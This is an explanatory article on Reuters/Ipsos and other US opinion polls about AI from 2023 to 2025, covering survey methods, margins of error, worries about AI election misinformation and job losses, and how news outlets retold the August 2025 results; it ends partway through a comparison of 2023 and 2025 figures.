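# Reuters/Ipsos polling on American attitudes to AI, 2024 to 2025

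## How do Reuters/Ipsos polls work, and when did they ask about AI?

Reuters/Ipsos polls are surveys of US public opinion that the polling company Ipsos conducts for the news agency Reuters. Most of their questions concern presidents, elections and the economy, but a few of the polls since 2023 have also covered artificial intelligence (AI). In the best known of these, conducted from August 13 to 18, 2025, 71% of 4,446 adults said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. How well that figure represents all US adults depends on how Ipsos selected the respondents and processed their answers.

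### Who does what

Ipsos began in France in 1975, operates in 90 markets and has some 5,000 clients, including Reuters. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), Ipsos' press release on the August poll, uses the standard description of the arrangement, that Ipsos conducted the survey "on behalf of Reuters". Ipsos draws the sample, runs the interviews and computes the results. It does not state in the release who drafts the questions, so a reader who finds a question's wording loaded cannot tell which partner chose it.

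Results come out as a news story, a press release and a topline, the document that gives the exact questions and the percentage for each answer. Reuters (2025) reported on fears of job losses from AI on August 19, 2025, a day after the interviews ended. Ipsos published its press release on August 25 and led with support for regulation. Both drew on the same topline (Ipsos, 2025), which has 13 items on AI in 45 pages that deal mostly with Donald Trump, the two parties, tariffs and Gaza.

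Ipsos can also publish before Reuters. On May 16, 2023, Ipsos (2023) issued a release that began with the Republican presidential primary and ended with AI. The next day, Reuters published *61% of Americans think AI threatens humanity's future* (2023), a story about the AI answers. Interview dates and the topline are a better basis for comparing these polls than headlines and publication dates, which Reuters and Ipsos choose separately.

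### How Ipsos makes a KnowledgePanel poll

For the August 2025 poll, Ipsos used KnowledgePanel, its standing panel of US adults who answer surveys online. The panel averaged about 61,000 active members a month in 2025, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026). Ipsos picks people at random, and every household has a known chance of selection. This produces a probability sample, which makes it possible to calculate how far off a result is likely to be by chance alone. People cannot volunteer and "must be invited to join", according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel* web page.

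Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling households from the US Postal Service's file of delivery addresses, according to a method note from Elon University (2024), which also uses the panel. Pew Research Center (2024) traces the panel to 1999, when Knowledge Networks recruited members by dialling random telephone numbers. Recruitment moved to postal addresses in 2009 because a growing share of households had only cellphones.

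The chosen households receive a mailed invitation in English and Spanish with $1 in cash (Ipsos, *KnowledgePanel Representativeness 2025*, 2025). They can accept by prepaid envelope, toll-free number or website. If a household does not reply, an interviewer may call, provided Ipsos has its telephone number. If Ipsos has no number, it takes no further action (Ipsos, 2021). The panel's operators have given households that are offline a web-enabled device and free internet service so that they can take part. New members fill in a profile questionnaire, and Ipsos later uses their answers to draw samples and weight results.

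For each poll, Ipsos then selects a sample of members, who answer online when it suits them. The panel resembles the adult population fairly closely, but some groups drop out faster than others, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sampling and Weighting Methodology*. Some members invited to a poll also ignore it.

In a talk for Ipsos, Coopersmith (2026) describes how the company weights responses in two stages. Ipsos first gives each person a weight that reflects their probability of selection, then adjusts those weights to correct for people who did not respond. As a hypothetical example of the second stage, suppose adults without a college degree are 60% of the population but only 50% of the interviews. Each of their answers then counts as 60/50, or 1.2 answers, and each graduate's counts as 40/50, or 0.8. In practice, Ipsos has to match many such targets at once.

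In August 2025 the targets were gender by age, race and ethnicity, census region, metropolitan status, education, household income and party identification. Ipsos took the demographic targets from the Census Bureau's March 2024 Current Population Survey and the party targets from the 2025 edition of NPORS, an annual reference survey by Pew Research Center. The method note in Ipsos' *Half support banning TikTok, as the 2024 presidential election remains a toss-up* (2024) shows that party was not a target in April 2024. If Republicans happen to be more willing to answer in a given week, the results will tilt, and a party target lets Ipsos correct this as long as the Pew figures are right.

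Ipsos recruits panel members in English and Spanish but conducted the August poll only in English. It counted 3,749 Spanish-language members in 2025, about 6% of the panel. Weighting can't correct for this gap, because any extra weight given to Hispanic respondents goes to those who took the survey in English.

### What the margin of error covers

A margin of error is the range around a result that chance in sampling would explain 95% of the time. For the August 2025 poll Ipsos put it at plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. The calculation is short:

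1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.11 / 4,446) ≈ 0.0155, or about 1.5 points

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the mean that covers 95% of a normal distribution. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion splits evenly. An even split gives the largest margin, and the margin for a result of 70% is slightly smaller. The 4,446 is the number of interviews. Reuters rounded the result up and reported it as "about 2 percentage points".

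The remaining number, 1.11, is the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance of the results. Unequal weights make a sample behave like a smaller one, because some people's answers count for more than others'. In the made-up case above, half the weights are 1.2 and half are 0.8. Their average is 1 and the average of their squares is 1.04, so the design effect is 1.04. With a design effect of 1.11, the 4,446 interviews of August 2025 carry about as much information as 4,005 unweighted ones. The design effect also differed between two polls from the 2024 campaign. In August Ipsos (2024) reported a margin of error of 1.7 points on 4,253 interviews, and in October Ipsos (2024) reported 1.6 points on 4,129. Only a lower design effect can explain why the October poll had a narrower margin with fewer interviews.

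Sample size matters far more, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many interviews, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Many Reuters/Ipsos polls have only about 1,000 respondents. Four days after the large August 2025 survey closed, Ipsos began a shorter one for Reuters, which interviewed 1,022 adults and had a margin of 3.2 points (Ipsos, 2025). An April 2024 poll also had 1,022 interviews, with a design effect of 1.08 (Ipsos, 2024), and the same formula gives a margin of 3.2 points.

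Subgroups have wider margins of error for the same reason. The August 2025 sample included 1,346 Democrats, 1,393 Republicans and 1,197 independents. Ipsos gives no margins for these groups in its method note, but if the design effect of 1.11 holds within each, they are about 2.8, 2.8 and 3.0 points. The gap between two groups is subject to sampling error in both, so Democrats and Republicans have to differ by about 4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Results for very small groups are close to useless. One follow-up question about Trump went to only 20 Democrats, for whom the formula gives a margin of about 23 points. Ipsos does sometimes publish subgroup margins. For a poll after the September 2024 presidential debate, Ipsos (2024) gave a margin of 2.5 points for all 1,690 respondents and 5.2 points for the 388 independents who were registered to vote.

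These margins of error cover only the chance variation that comes from drawing a sample. Coopersmith cites a 2023 study by Link and colleagues that compared KnowledgePanel results with outside benchmarks and found an average difference of 3.3 points. That is more than twice the margin of the August poll, and it is probably the better guide to how far a single percentage might be off. However, the study used questions whose answers could be checked against outside data, and no such data exist for worry about AI.

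Non-response is one source of the extra error. Ipsos reported in 2021 that response rates to its panel invitations had been falling, as they had for surveys generally. Researchers dispute how closely response rates track bias, since a low rate biases a poll only when the people who decline differ from those who respond on what the poll measures. Coopersmith says differences in political attitudes are a concern across the industry, and weighting by party partly addresses them. For polls on AI, people who decline to join an online panel may also feel differently about new technology, and Ipsos has no weighting target for attitudes to technology.

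The margin of error also doesn't account for the effects of wording and question order. In August 2025 respondents could answer "don't know" to statements such as "AI is bad for humanity", but the questions on how concerned they were about AI did not offer that option. Someone with no real view had to pick a level of concern or skip the question. The topline lists the item on AI and jobs straight after questions about a recession, Social Security and the stock market. It is unknown whether this order primed people to think of economic trouble. Testing this would require a second group that was asked the AI questions first.

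### The opt-in poll of 2023

The Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, which 4,415 adults answered online, looks much like its 2025 successor but used a different kind of sample. Ipsos recruited people from its own volunteer panel, from partners' panels and through "river" sampling, which means inviting people to take a survey on the spot while they browse the web. This is an opt-in sample. Because participants volunteer and Ipsos doesn't choose them from a list of the population, nobody knows what chance any given adult had of taking part.

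Ipsos therefore wrote that margins of error do not apply to such polls, and instead reported a credibility interval of plus or minus 1.8 points. The two are calculated in nearly the same way, but the credibility interval depends on the assumption that the volunteers, once weighted by age, education, party and so on, think like the people who never volunteered. That is a strong assumption to make about opinions on AI when the sample was recruited on the internet, although the direction of any error is hard to guess.

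The 2023 sample also needed heavier weighting. Its design effect was 1.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 2,940 unweighted interviews. Besides the interval of 1.8 points, the Ipsos release gives one "adjusted for design effect" of 3.3 points, which looks like a mistake. The usual formula, with 4,415 interviews and a design effect of 1.5, yields 1.8, so the smaller figure already includes the adjustment. The intervals that Ipsos lists for Democrats, Republicans and independents are consistent with this.

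Party breakdowns are also hard to compare between the two years. Independents made up 11% of respondents in 2023 (477 of 4,415) and 27% in 2025 (1,197 of 4,446). The most likely reason is that Ipsos counted people who lean towards a party as members of it in 2023 but as independents in 2025. If so, the party figures for the two years cover different groups of people.

### Polls with questions on AI

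At least three Reuters/Ipsos polls from 2023 to 2026 included questions about AI. There may be others, since a single question is easy to miss in a long topline.

| Interviews | Adults | Sample | Place of AI in the poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 9–15, 2023 | 4,415 | Opt-in | One topic beside the 2024 primaries and the debt ceiling |
| August 13–18, 2025 | 4,446 | Probability (KnowledgePanel) | 13 items in a long political survey |
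| June 2026 | Not given in Ipsos' summary | Not given in Ipsos' summary | AI data centers |

The last entry comes from Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of its polling on the subject from August 2026.

Ipsos prints codes beside its questions, with a suffix that seems to mark the year in which it started a series. The match-up between Kamala Harris and Trump, for instance, has Y24. In the August 2025 topline, the agree-or-disagree statements about AI have Y23, while the questions about concern have Y25. If the suffix does mark the starting year, the statements go back to 2023, and three of them do appear in the May 2023 release in almost the same words. The question about AI and permanent job losses would then be new in 2025, with no earlier Reuters/Ipsos figure to compare it with.

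We found no Reuters/Ipsos poll from 2024 with an AI question, even though AI fakes were a public worry in that year's presidential election. In a survey about technology on April 29–30, Ipsos asked about TikTok, its Chinese owner, spying, and trust in companies with personal data, but not about AI. In August it asked respondents which of 14 issues mattered most to them, and AI was not on the list. In September it asked how concerned people were about five problems, including the national debt and gun violence, but not AI. We may have missed an AI question in another poll that year.

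Ipsos asked 1,020 adults from KnowledgePanel about AI and the election in a survey for Elon University on April 19–21, 2024.

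## What did Americans say about AI and misinformation in the 2024 election?

Two Reuters/Ipsos polls from 2024 covered related subjects but did not ask about AI. In March, 51% of 4,094 adults told Ipsos (2024) they were worried that a presidential candidate would steal an election, and 65% worried that partisan state legislatures would overturn the popular vote. In the April survey on TikTok, 58% told Ipsos that the Chinese government uses the app to influence American opinion, including 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats. In August 2025, 77% worried that AI could stir up political chaos, Reuters reported, but no comparable question is known from the Reuters/Ipsos polls of the campaign.

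Other surveys did include questions about AI, and Ipsos ran some of them for clients other than Reuters. The questions covered whether Americans expected people to misuse AI in the campaign, whether they worried about it, and whether they distrusted chatbots' answers. A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. For example, someone can expect many AI fakes without worrying about them.

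### Expecting misuse

The highest figure for expected misuse comes from an April 2024 survey that Ipsos ran for Elon University, in which 78% of 1,020 adults thought that at least one of three abuses of AI was likely to affect the outcome of the presidential election (Rainie and Husser, 2024, *AI & Politics '24*). The three abuses were manipulating social media, for instance through fake accounts and bots (73%), spreading fake information, video and audio (70%), and targeting some voters to convince them not to vote (62%). Supporters of both parties were equally likely to expect such effects. The margin of error was 3.2 points.

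The 78% includes everyone who answered "very" or "somewhat" likely to any of the three items, so it is at least as high as the figure for any single item. In Elon University Poll's *AI and elections, politics and democracy* (2024), 37% of respondents answered "very likely" for social media manipulation, 37% for fake material and 26% for discouraging voters. The question was about whether these uses of AI would affect the election's outcome. Rainie and Husser sometimes shorten this to a belief that AI "will be used" in these ways, but a respondent who expected many fakes and no effect on the result would have had to answer "not likely".

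Earlier in the same survey, Ipsos asked a more general question about whether AI would help or hurt the election process. Only 39% said it would hurt, 5% said it would help, 17% expected little effect and 37% were not sure, compared with 16% to 18% who were not sure about the three specific abuses. People probably find concrete examples easier to react to than an abstract question. Question order may also have mattered, because the topline lists six items about spotting faked photos, video and audio between the two questions, which could have put fakes on people's minds. The party pattern also changed with the wording, with 49% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats saying AI would hurt the process.

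On those six items, people were more confident in their own ability to detect fakes than in that of other voters. For photos, 69% were not confident that most voters could detect a fake, and 45% were not confident that they could themselves. For audio, the shares were 70% and 52%. The questions referred to material that someone had "digitally altered or faked", which covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Asked what penalty candidates should face if proven to have made such fakes maliciously, 46% chose a ban or removal from office, 36% criminal prosecution, 12% a serious fine and 4% no penalty.

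*Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports a survey of 9,720 adults conducted from August 26 to September 2. In it, 39% expected people to use AI mostly for bad purposes during the campaign, 5% mostly for good ones, and 27% about equally for both. The 39% is half of Elon's 78%, but Pew asked people to weigh good uses against bad ones, and someone who expected both could still have thought the bad ones might sway the result.

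A month before the election, Ipsos (2024) asked 1,085 adults a broader question in a poll on consumer behavior. 66% expected online misinformation to get worse as AI tools spread, including 42% who said "a lot worse", and 23% expected it to get better. Of the eight subjects in the question, which ranged from road safety to job prospects, respondents were most pessimistic about misinformation. The question mentioned that things might "stay the same", but the published answers do not include that option, so people who expected no change apparently had to choose a direction or say they didn't know.

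### Worry about fakes

Pew asked how concerned people were that those seeking to influence the election would use AI to create and spread fake or misleading information about the candidates and campaigns. Overall, 57% were extremely or very concerned, with almost no difference between Republicans (56%) and Democrats (58%). Views differed more by age, with 68% of people aged 65 and over that concerned, compared with 48% of those under 30. Only 20% of Americans were confident that companies such as Facebook, X, TikTok and Google would prevent misuse of their platforms to influence the election.

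Republicans and Democrats also agreed about made-up news in general. Ipsos polled 1,020 KnowledgePanel members for Project Liberty, an internet reform initiative. In its *Project Liberty Survey* (2024), 56% called false or made-up news a big problem in the election and 32% called it somewhat of a problem. The share who chose "big problem" was 58% in both parties. The question did not mention AI. Ipsos released the results on June 11 under the title *Most Americans feel fake news will be a big problem* (2024), but it had conducted the interviews three months earlier, on March 1–3.

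People can agree on the size of the problem and still disagree about what is fake. In Ipsos' *Americans blame social media, elected officials, TV and cable news* (2024), a KnowledgePanel poll from January, Republicans and Democrats defined "fake news" differently, and Republicans were far more likely to blame television and cable networks for creating it. The two parties' figures in Pew's survey were nearly identical, but respondents there may also have had different culprits in mind.

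### Distrust of chatbots

The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed 1,019 adults from July 29 to August 8 and found that 64% were not confident that information from AI chatbots or search results is reliable and factual (AP-NORC, 2024). The data nonprofit USAFacts funded the survey, which used a probability sample and had a margin of error of 4 points. The question was about AI information in general, not election information, but Fortune's headline for the news story by Swenson and Sanders (2024), *Most Americans don’t trust AI, chatbots or search results*, applied the distrust to election information.

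Only 27% of respondents trusted AI at least a moderate amount to provide accurate information about the election's outcome. Some 43% thought AI would make it harder to find factual information about the election, while 16% thought it would make it easier.

People distrusted many sources besides chatbots. In USAFacts' *State of the facts 2024* (2024), which presents the same poll, 51% said the results of AI chat programs are rarely or never based on facts. The share was 57% for Donald Trump's campaign messages, 45% for Kamala Harris's, and 35% for reporting from the media. Another 8% thought chatbot results were always or often factual, a smaller share than for either campaign.

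Many of these opinions must have come from people with little experience of the tools. In the Elon survey, 23% of adults had used a chatbot. In the Project Liberty poll, 84% said they never used ChatGPT, Bard or another AI service to check election news, and 6% did so often or sometimes. The previous autumn, AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) found that 14% were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the election. People who avoid chatbots aren't exposed to the chatbots' mistakes, but they can still come across fake videos that others have made and shared.

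### Politicians or AI?

Americans seem less worried about AI when they have to weigh it against other sources of falsehood. In an online Harris Poll survey of 2,122 adults on September 12–14, 2024, 51% named politicians spreading falsehoods as their top concern about misinformation. Axios' *Americans blame politicians for misinformation* (2024) reported the figure, and Geo News' *US voters worry about lying politicians more than AI misinformation*, an AFP story, repeated it in October.

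Respondents to that survey could pick up to three top concerns, and the published results do not show how many of the 51% who picked politicians would have put them first. Axios reports that 35% of respondents picked AI deceiving people, the same share that picked social media companies failing to stop misinformation, while 30% picked foreign governments.

This does not conflict with the 57% in Pew's survey, since a person can be very concerned about AI fakes and still choose three other concerns from a list. The timing may have favored politicians as an answer, because Harris polled people during the controversy over the Republican ticket's baseless claims that immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. Yet Republicans were almost as worried about politicians' falsehoods as everyone else. The order also differed in another poll. When Ipsos asked in January who was most responsible for creating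 fake news, 25% said social media platforms and 19% said politicians.

### Did news coverage cause the worry?

In an August 2023 survey of 1,000 American adults, 83.4% were concerned that AI could be used to spread misinformation during the 2024 election. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025), a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reports the result. The research firm Dynata conducted the survey five months before AI-generated phone calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary.

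The 83.4% is far above Pew's 57%, but the two figures count different answers. Dynata's figure combines the 44.6% who were "very concerned" with the 38.8% who were "somewhat concerned", while Pew's leaves out such milder worry. Dynata also filled demographic quotas instead of choosing people at random.

Yan and colleagues looked for the sources of the worry using logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of being worried divided by the chance of not being worried, and an odds ratio of 1 means that two groups have the same odds. People who had used ChatGPT, DALL-E or a similar tool had practically the same odds of being worried as people who had not (odds ratio 1.04). The odds rose by a factor of 1.28 with each step on a seven-step scale of how often people followed news about AI. They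 were 1.47 times as high among people who got such news from television as among those who did not.

The link between television and worry is modest in percentage terms. A person with an 83.4% chance of being worried has odds of about 5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by television's odds ratio of 1.47 gives 7.4 to 1, or an 88% chance, which is about 5 points higher. The plausible range for the ratio is 1.03 to 2.11, which narrowly excludes 1, or no difference. Television also stands out less than the study's summary suggests, because the estimate for print news was almost as large, though too imprecise to be statistically significant.

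The paper says in places that AI news "contributes to" concern, but a single survey cannot show that. People who are uneasy about AI may seek out more news about it, or something else could produce both the unease and the news consumption. Television viewers in the sample were older, and the link between television and worry was strongest among people aged 65 and over, who were also the most worried group in Pew's survey. The regression adjusts for age, but not for factors left out of the model, such as interest in politics or general anxiety.

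Yan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They did not measure how television covered AI, and they relied on people's own accounts of what they watched, which are often inaccurate. Randomly assigning people to see different coverage would be a much better test. Following the same people over time would at least show whether they watched the news before they became worried or after.

### What AI did in the campaign

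Opinion polls cannot show how much AI changed the election, but real incidents lay behind the worry. Besides the fake Biden calls, Swenson and Sanders describe false images of Harris in a communist uniform and Trump in handcuffs. In August 2024, several secretaries of state warned that X's chatbot was spreading false election information, and X changed it to direct users to a federal website first. Yan and colleagues also cite disclosures by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, about attempts to use its models to manipulate public opinion.

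It is much less clear how many voters came across such material. In a Morning Consult poll of 2,001 registered voters on October 16–19, 55% said they had come across AI-generated fake information during the campaign. ARI's *Polling shows most voters say they’ve been exposed to AI misinformation* presents this as evidence that such content is "everywhere". ARI is an advocacy group, and the poll recorded only what people believed they had seen. About half of adults in the Elon survey doubted that they could spot faked video or audio, so some voters will have missed fakes. Others will have mistaken real material for fake. In the Project Liberty poll, 24% said they had encountered political news that they thought was false and later found to be true.

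It is harder still to establish whether AI fakes affected votes. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which political messages written by AI were highly persuasive, sometimes more so than messages written by people, but they also cite researchers who consider the alarm overblown. In their paper, which appeared nearly three months after the election, they still called it uncertain whether the public's concerns had been warranted. To settle that, researchers would need to know who saw AI fakes and whether the fakes changed how those people voted or kept them from voting.

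## What did the August 2025 poll ask, and what did people answer?

Ipsos asked 13 questions about AI in its August 2025 survey for Reuters. In four, it asked how concerned people were about something AI might cause; in eight, whether they agreed with a statement; and in one, whether they supported a policy. The answer options differed between these formats, which affects both the percentages and what they mean.

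### Four worries

The concern questions all began "How concerned are you about the following when it comes to Artificial intelligence (AI)…?" Respondents could answer "very", "somewhat", "not very" or "not at all" concerned. The table gives percentages from the Ipsos topline. "Total" is the sum of the "very" and "somewhat" answers, and the party columns show the same sum for each group.

| Item | Very | Somewhat | Total | Not concerned | Dem. | Rep. | Ind. |
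|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI being used to cause political chaos by our rivals" | 41 | 36 | 77 | 21 | 85 | 78 | 76 |
| "AI putting too many people out of work permanently" | 30 | 41 | 71 | 28 | 78 | 70 | 67 |
| "People replacing their in-person relationships with AI companions" | 33 | 33 | 66 | 33 | 68 | 69 | 64 |
| "The amount of electricity required to use AI" | 28 | 33 | 61 | 37 | 69 | 55 | 61 |

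The three party columns leave out 510 respondents, so the totals are not simply an average of them.

Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every AI issue except AI companions, where the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The widest gap, on electricity, was 14 points, which is modest for this survey. On questions in the same format, 91% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were concerned about a recession, and 39% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans were concerned about unauthorized immigration.

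Concern about AI and jobs, at 71%, was about as common as concern about a recession, at 73%. More people, 78%, were concerned about Social Security being unreliable or unavailable when they need it. Ipsos asked about eight subjects in this format, and a majority said they were concerned about each one. The lowest total was 58%, for the stock market.

### What the 71% means

Most of the 71% who were concerned about jobs said they were "somewhat concerned". That answer could come from someone who thinks about AI and jobs every week, or from someone who had never considered the matter before being asked. If only "very concerned" answers are counted, political chaos stays first at 41%, but AI companions move up to second at 33%, ahead of jobs at 30% and electricity at 28%.

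As with AI fakes in the election, people's level of worry doesn't show how likely they think the outcome is. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of permanent mass unemployment could reasonably be very concerned, while someone who is sure it will come might not be, if they expect governments to share out the wealth that AI creates. Lange and Alper, who wrote the Reuters story, noted that there were few signs of mass unemployment at the time, with a jobless rate of 4.2% in July. People could still reasonably worry, since the question was about what AI might do and set no date.

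Other pollsters have asked for predictions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), for example, includes a survey question on whether AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years. In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, released in April 2025, Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear.

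The wording of the jobs item may also have affected the answers. "Too many" may have led more people to say they were concerned, since few would be comfortable with "too many" people out of work from any cause, and respondents had to decide for themselves how many that is. "Permanently" may have had the opposite effect, because someone who fears only temporary layoffs could honestly answer "not concerned". The 28% who were not concerned may have thought such losses unlikely, or likely but bearable, and their answers don't show which.

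In the poll, 66% of respondents were concerned about people replacing their in-person relationships with AI companions, and 39% disagreed with a separate statement that AI "could one day be a source of companionship or emotional support". Those shares add up to 105%, so at least about 5% of respondents must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible, since a person may think a chatbot can't offer real companionship and worry about others for that reason.

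### Who are "our rivals"?

Ipsos did not define "our rivals" in the item on political chaos. Foreign governments are probably the most natural reading, but some Democrats and Republicans may have thought of each other. High concern in both parties therefore does not show that they had the same rivals in mind.

In their Reuters story, Lange and Alper left out the question's reference to "our rivals" and wrote that 77% worried AI "could be used to stir up political chaos". They took this as a sign of unease over realistic AI videos of imaginary events. Their example was a fake video of former president Barack Obama being arrested, which President Trump had posted on social media in July. That example fits their paraphrase better than it fits the question, because a respondent who took "our rivals" to mean foreign powers was not giving an opinion on videos posted by the American president.

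Two closer retellings, *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) and GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*, put "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals" in quotation marks. That phrase is not in the topline either, and it removes an ambiguity in the original wording.

The 77% thus measures worry about an opponent using AI. Logically, at least as many people should worry about political chaos from any source, but survey answers are not always consistent, as with the specific and general questions in the Elon University survey.

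### Eight statements

For the eight statements, respondents could agree or disagree "strongly" or "somewhat", or choose "don't know". The table shortens some of the statements slightly. The party columns show the share who agreed.

| Statement | Agree | Strongly agree | Disagree | Don't know | Dem. | Rep. | Ind. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI to ensure public safety | 68 | 33 | 14 | 16 | 78 | 69 | 67 |
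| AI will have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control | 67 | 30 | 14 | 18 | 72 | 67 | 68 |
| The government should regulate AI to ensure economic stability | 61 | 25 | 17 | 21 | 69 | 62 | 60 |
| AI's uncontrollable effects could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind | 58 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 65 | 58 | 57 |
| The government should NOT use AI to determine the target of a military strike | 48 | 29 | 24 | 26 | 55 | 45 | 48 |
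| AI is bad for humanity | 47 | 16 | 31 | 20 | 49 | 49 | 45 |
| AI could one day be a source of companionship or emotional support | 37 | 9 | 39 | 23 | 39 | 36 | 38 |
| AI will improve education | 36 | 7 | 40 | 23 | 39 | 38 | 36 |

More people agreed that AI may put the future of humankind at risk (58%) than that it is bad for humanity (47%). The first statement describes a worse outcome, but it is hedged with both "could" and "may", so someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but very unlikely can agree with it and still think that AI does more good than harm. "AI is bad for humanity" has no hedge, and only 16% strongly agreed with it. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 49% agreed with it at least somewhat.

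The 67% who foresaw uncontrollable consequences were making a prediction, because the statement used the word "will". But it did not specify how bad the consequences would be, so a respondent might have had in mind human extinction or something more like the side effects of social media.

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which researchers call acquiescence. This probably raised the figures for the warnings about AI, but it cannot explain the whole pattern, because more people disagreed than agreed with the two hopeful statements. The two-point difference on companionship could be chance. On education, 40% disagreed and 36% agreed, a gap that chance would not easily produce. Strong opinions on education were more lopsided, with 17% strongly disagreeing and 7% strongly agreeing. Those who disagreed that AI will improve education did not necessarily expect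 harm, since people who expect no change would also disagree.

The military item is harder to answer because it is worded negatively. Anyone who wanted the government to use AI to choose targets had to disagree with a statement that it should not. Ipsos printed "NOT" in capitals, which would have helped, but some people may still have misread the statement.

Lange and Alper reported that 48% said the government should "never" use AI in this way and 24% said it should allow such use. "Never" is stronger than what respondents agreed to, though it fits the 29% who strongly agreed better than the 19% who somewhat agreed. The 28% described in the story as not sure include the 26% who chose "don't know" and the 2% who skipped the item. That 26% was the highest "don't know" share of the eight statements, perhaps because few people have had reason to form an opinion on how armies pick targets.

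### Why 71% and 58% are not on one scale

The figures in the two tables for worry about AI taking jobs (71%) and about AI endangering humankind (58%) don't show which worry is more common, because only the statements, including the one on humankind, came with a "don't know" option. On humankind, 20% chose that option and another 2% skipped the item, while on jobs only 1% gave no answer.

A rough correction is to count only respondents who took a side. That gives 71 out of 99, or 72%, on jobs and 58 out of 78, or 74%, on humankind. This reverses the order of the two, although the difference is too small to mean much. The same calculation gives 83% for uncontrollable consequences and 60% for "bad for humanity".

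This correction assumes that undecided people would split like everyone else if they had to choose, and nobody knows whether they would. Agreement with the statement about humankind could have been anywhere from 58% to 78%, depending on their choices. Agreeing that something may happen is also different from being concerned about it.

A "not sure" option would probably have somewhat lowered the 71% who said they were concerned about jobs. Pew Research Center (2025) offered that option in its June 2025 questions about concerns over AI. It was chosen by 7% when asked whether people will become less able to do things on their own, and by 10% when asked whether people will miss opportunities by being too reluctant to use AI. If 10% of the August respondents had chosen "not sure" on jobs, and all of them would otherwise have said they were concerned, the total would have been 61%. The drop would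 probably have been smaller, since some of those choosing "not sure" would otherwise have said they were not concerned.

### Support for regulation

Ipsos stressed in its press release that support for regulating AI held across party lines. The topline results support this, with at least 60% of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreeing with both statements. But each statement ties regulation to a goal that almost everyone shares, and neither specifies a rule or a drawback. It is easier to agree that the government should ensure public safety than to back a particular law that might delay AI products or make them more expensive.

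In the item on policy, Ipsos asked whether people supported or opposed "placing fewer restrictions around how AI systems are developed and used". 26% were in favor and 70% were opposed, including 76% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans. Neither Lange and Alper's story nor the Ipsos release mentions this result. Supporters of regulation had to answer "oppose", so a tendency to say yes would have made them look fewer. Acquiescence is therefore unlikely to account for most of the support for regulation in the other two items.

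Respondents had no "don't know" option, and 40% were only somewhat opposed. The question also didn't include how many restrictions existed at the time. People who opposed "fewer" may have wanted new rules or been content with the existing ones.

### How the story changed in retelling

Lange and Alper opened their story by saying Americans are "deeply concerned" about permanent job losses, then gave the 71% figure. Allwork.Space's headline, *71% Of Americans Deeply Concerned About Widespread, Permanent Job Loss From AI* (2025), combined the two. In the poll, 30% said they were "very concerned", the strongest answer available.

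Other outlets reported people's concerns as beliefs. According to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*, 71% "believe AI could permanently wipe out too many jobs". HCAMag's *AI sparks job loss concerns in US, poll shows* lists things that Americans "believe AI will" do, including inciting political chaos (77%) and increasing electricity consumption (61%). The electricity figure shows best why this is wrong. Many of the 37% who were not concerned surely also believe that AI increases electricity consumption, but don't mind or don't expect it to cause trouble.

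A third change was in who the respondents were and whose jobs they had in mind. Davis wrote in *Entrepreneur* that "U.S. workers are increasingly fearful", but Ipsos interviewed adults in general, including retired people and students, and a single poll cannot show an increase. Ticong (2025), in *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss*, wrote that most Americans see AI as a threat to "their livelihoods", and the headline of Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs* makes the same mistake. The August question was about "too many people", so a retired person with no job to lose could be very concerned. A later Reuters/Ipsos poll did ask about respondents' own households, and 53% were worried, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

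Some of these differences may come from a shared source, perhaps a chart with shortened labels. Quartz and HCAMag both quote respondents as concerned that too many people "will lose" jobs, a wording found in neither the topline nor Lange and Alper's text. The two outlets also give results missing from Lange and Alper's text, such as the 47% who said AI is bad for humanity.

It is unclear whether politicians or campaigners made much use of the poll. Two senators who called for action on AI cited other surveys. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, an op-ed on his Senate website, Bernie Sanders cited a Blue Rose Research poll in which 56% of voters were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year. That threat is more personal than any in the August questions. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office includes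 a figure of 71%, but this is the share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly, not the August poll's 71% on job losses.

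## Did worry about AI grow, and do Pew and Gallup agree?

Worry about AI in general rose sharply between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, and the Pew and Gallup figures for 2026 are close to those for 2023. The share of Americans who expect AI to cost jobs has clearly grown since 2024. Reuters/Ipsos polls provide weaker evidence of both trends, because Ipsos changed its type of sample between 2023 and 2025.

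### Did fear for humanity fall?

In May 2023, 61% of respondents agreed that AI could put the future of humankind at risk, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, Reuters reported. In August 2025, 58% agreed and 20% disagreed. The margin for the difference combines the two published ranges:

√(1.8² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.3 points

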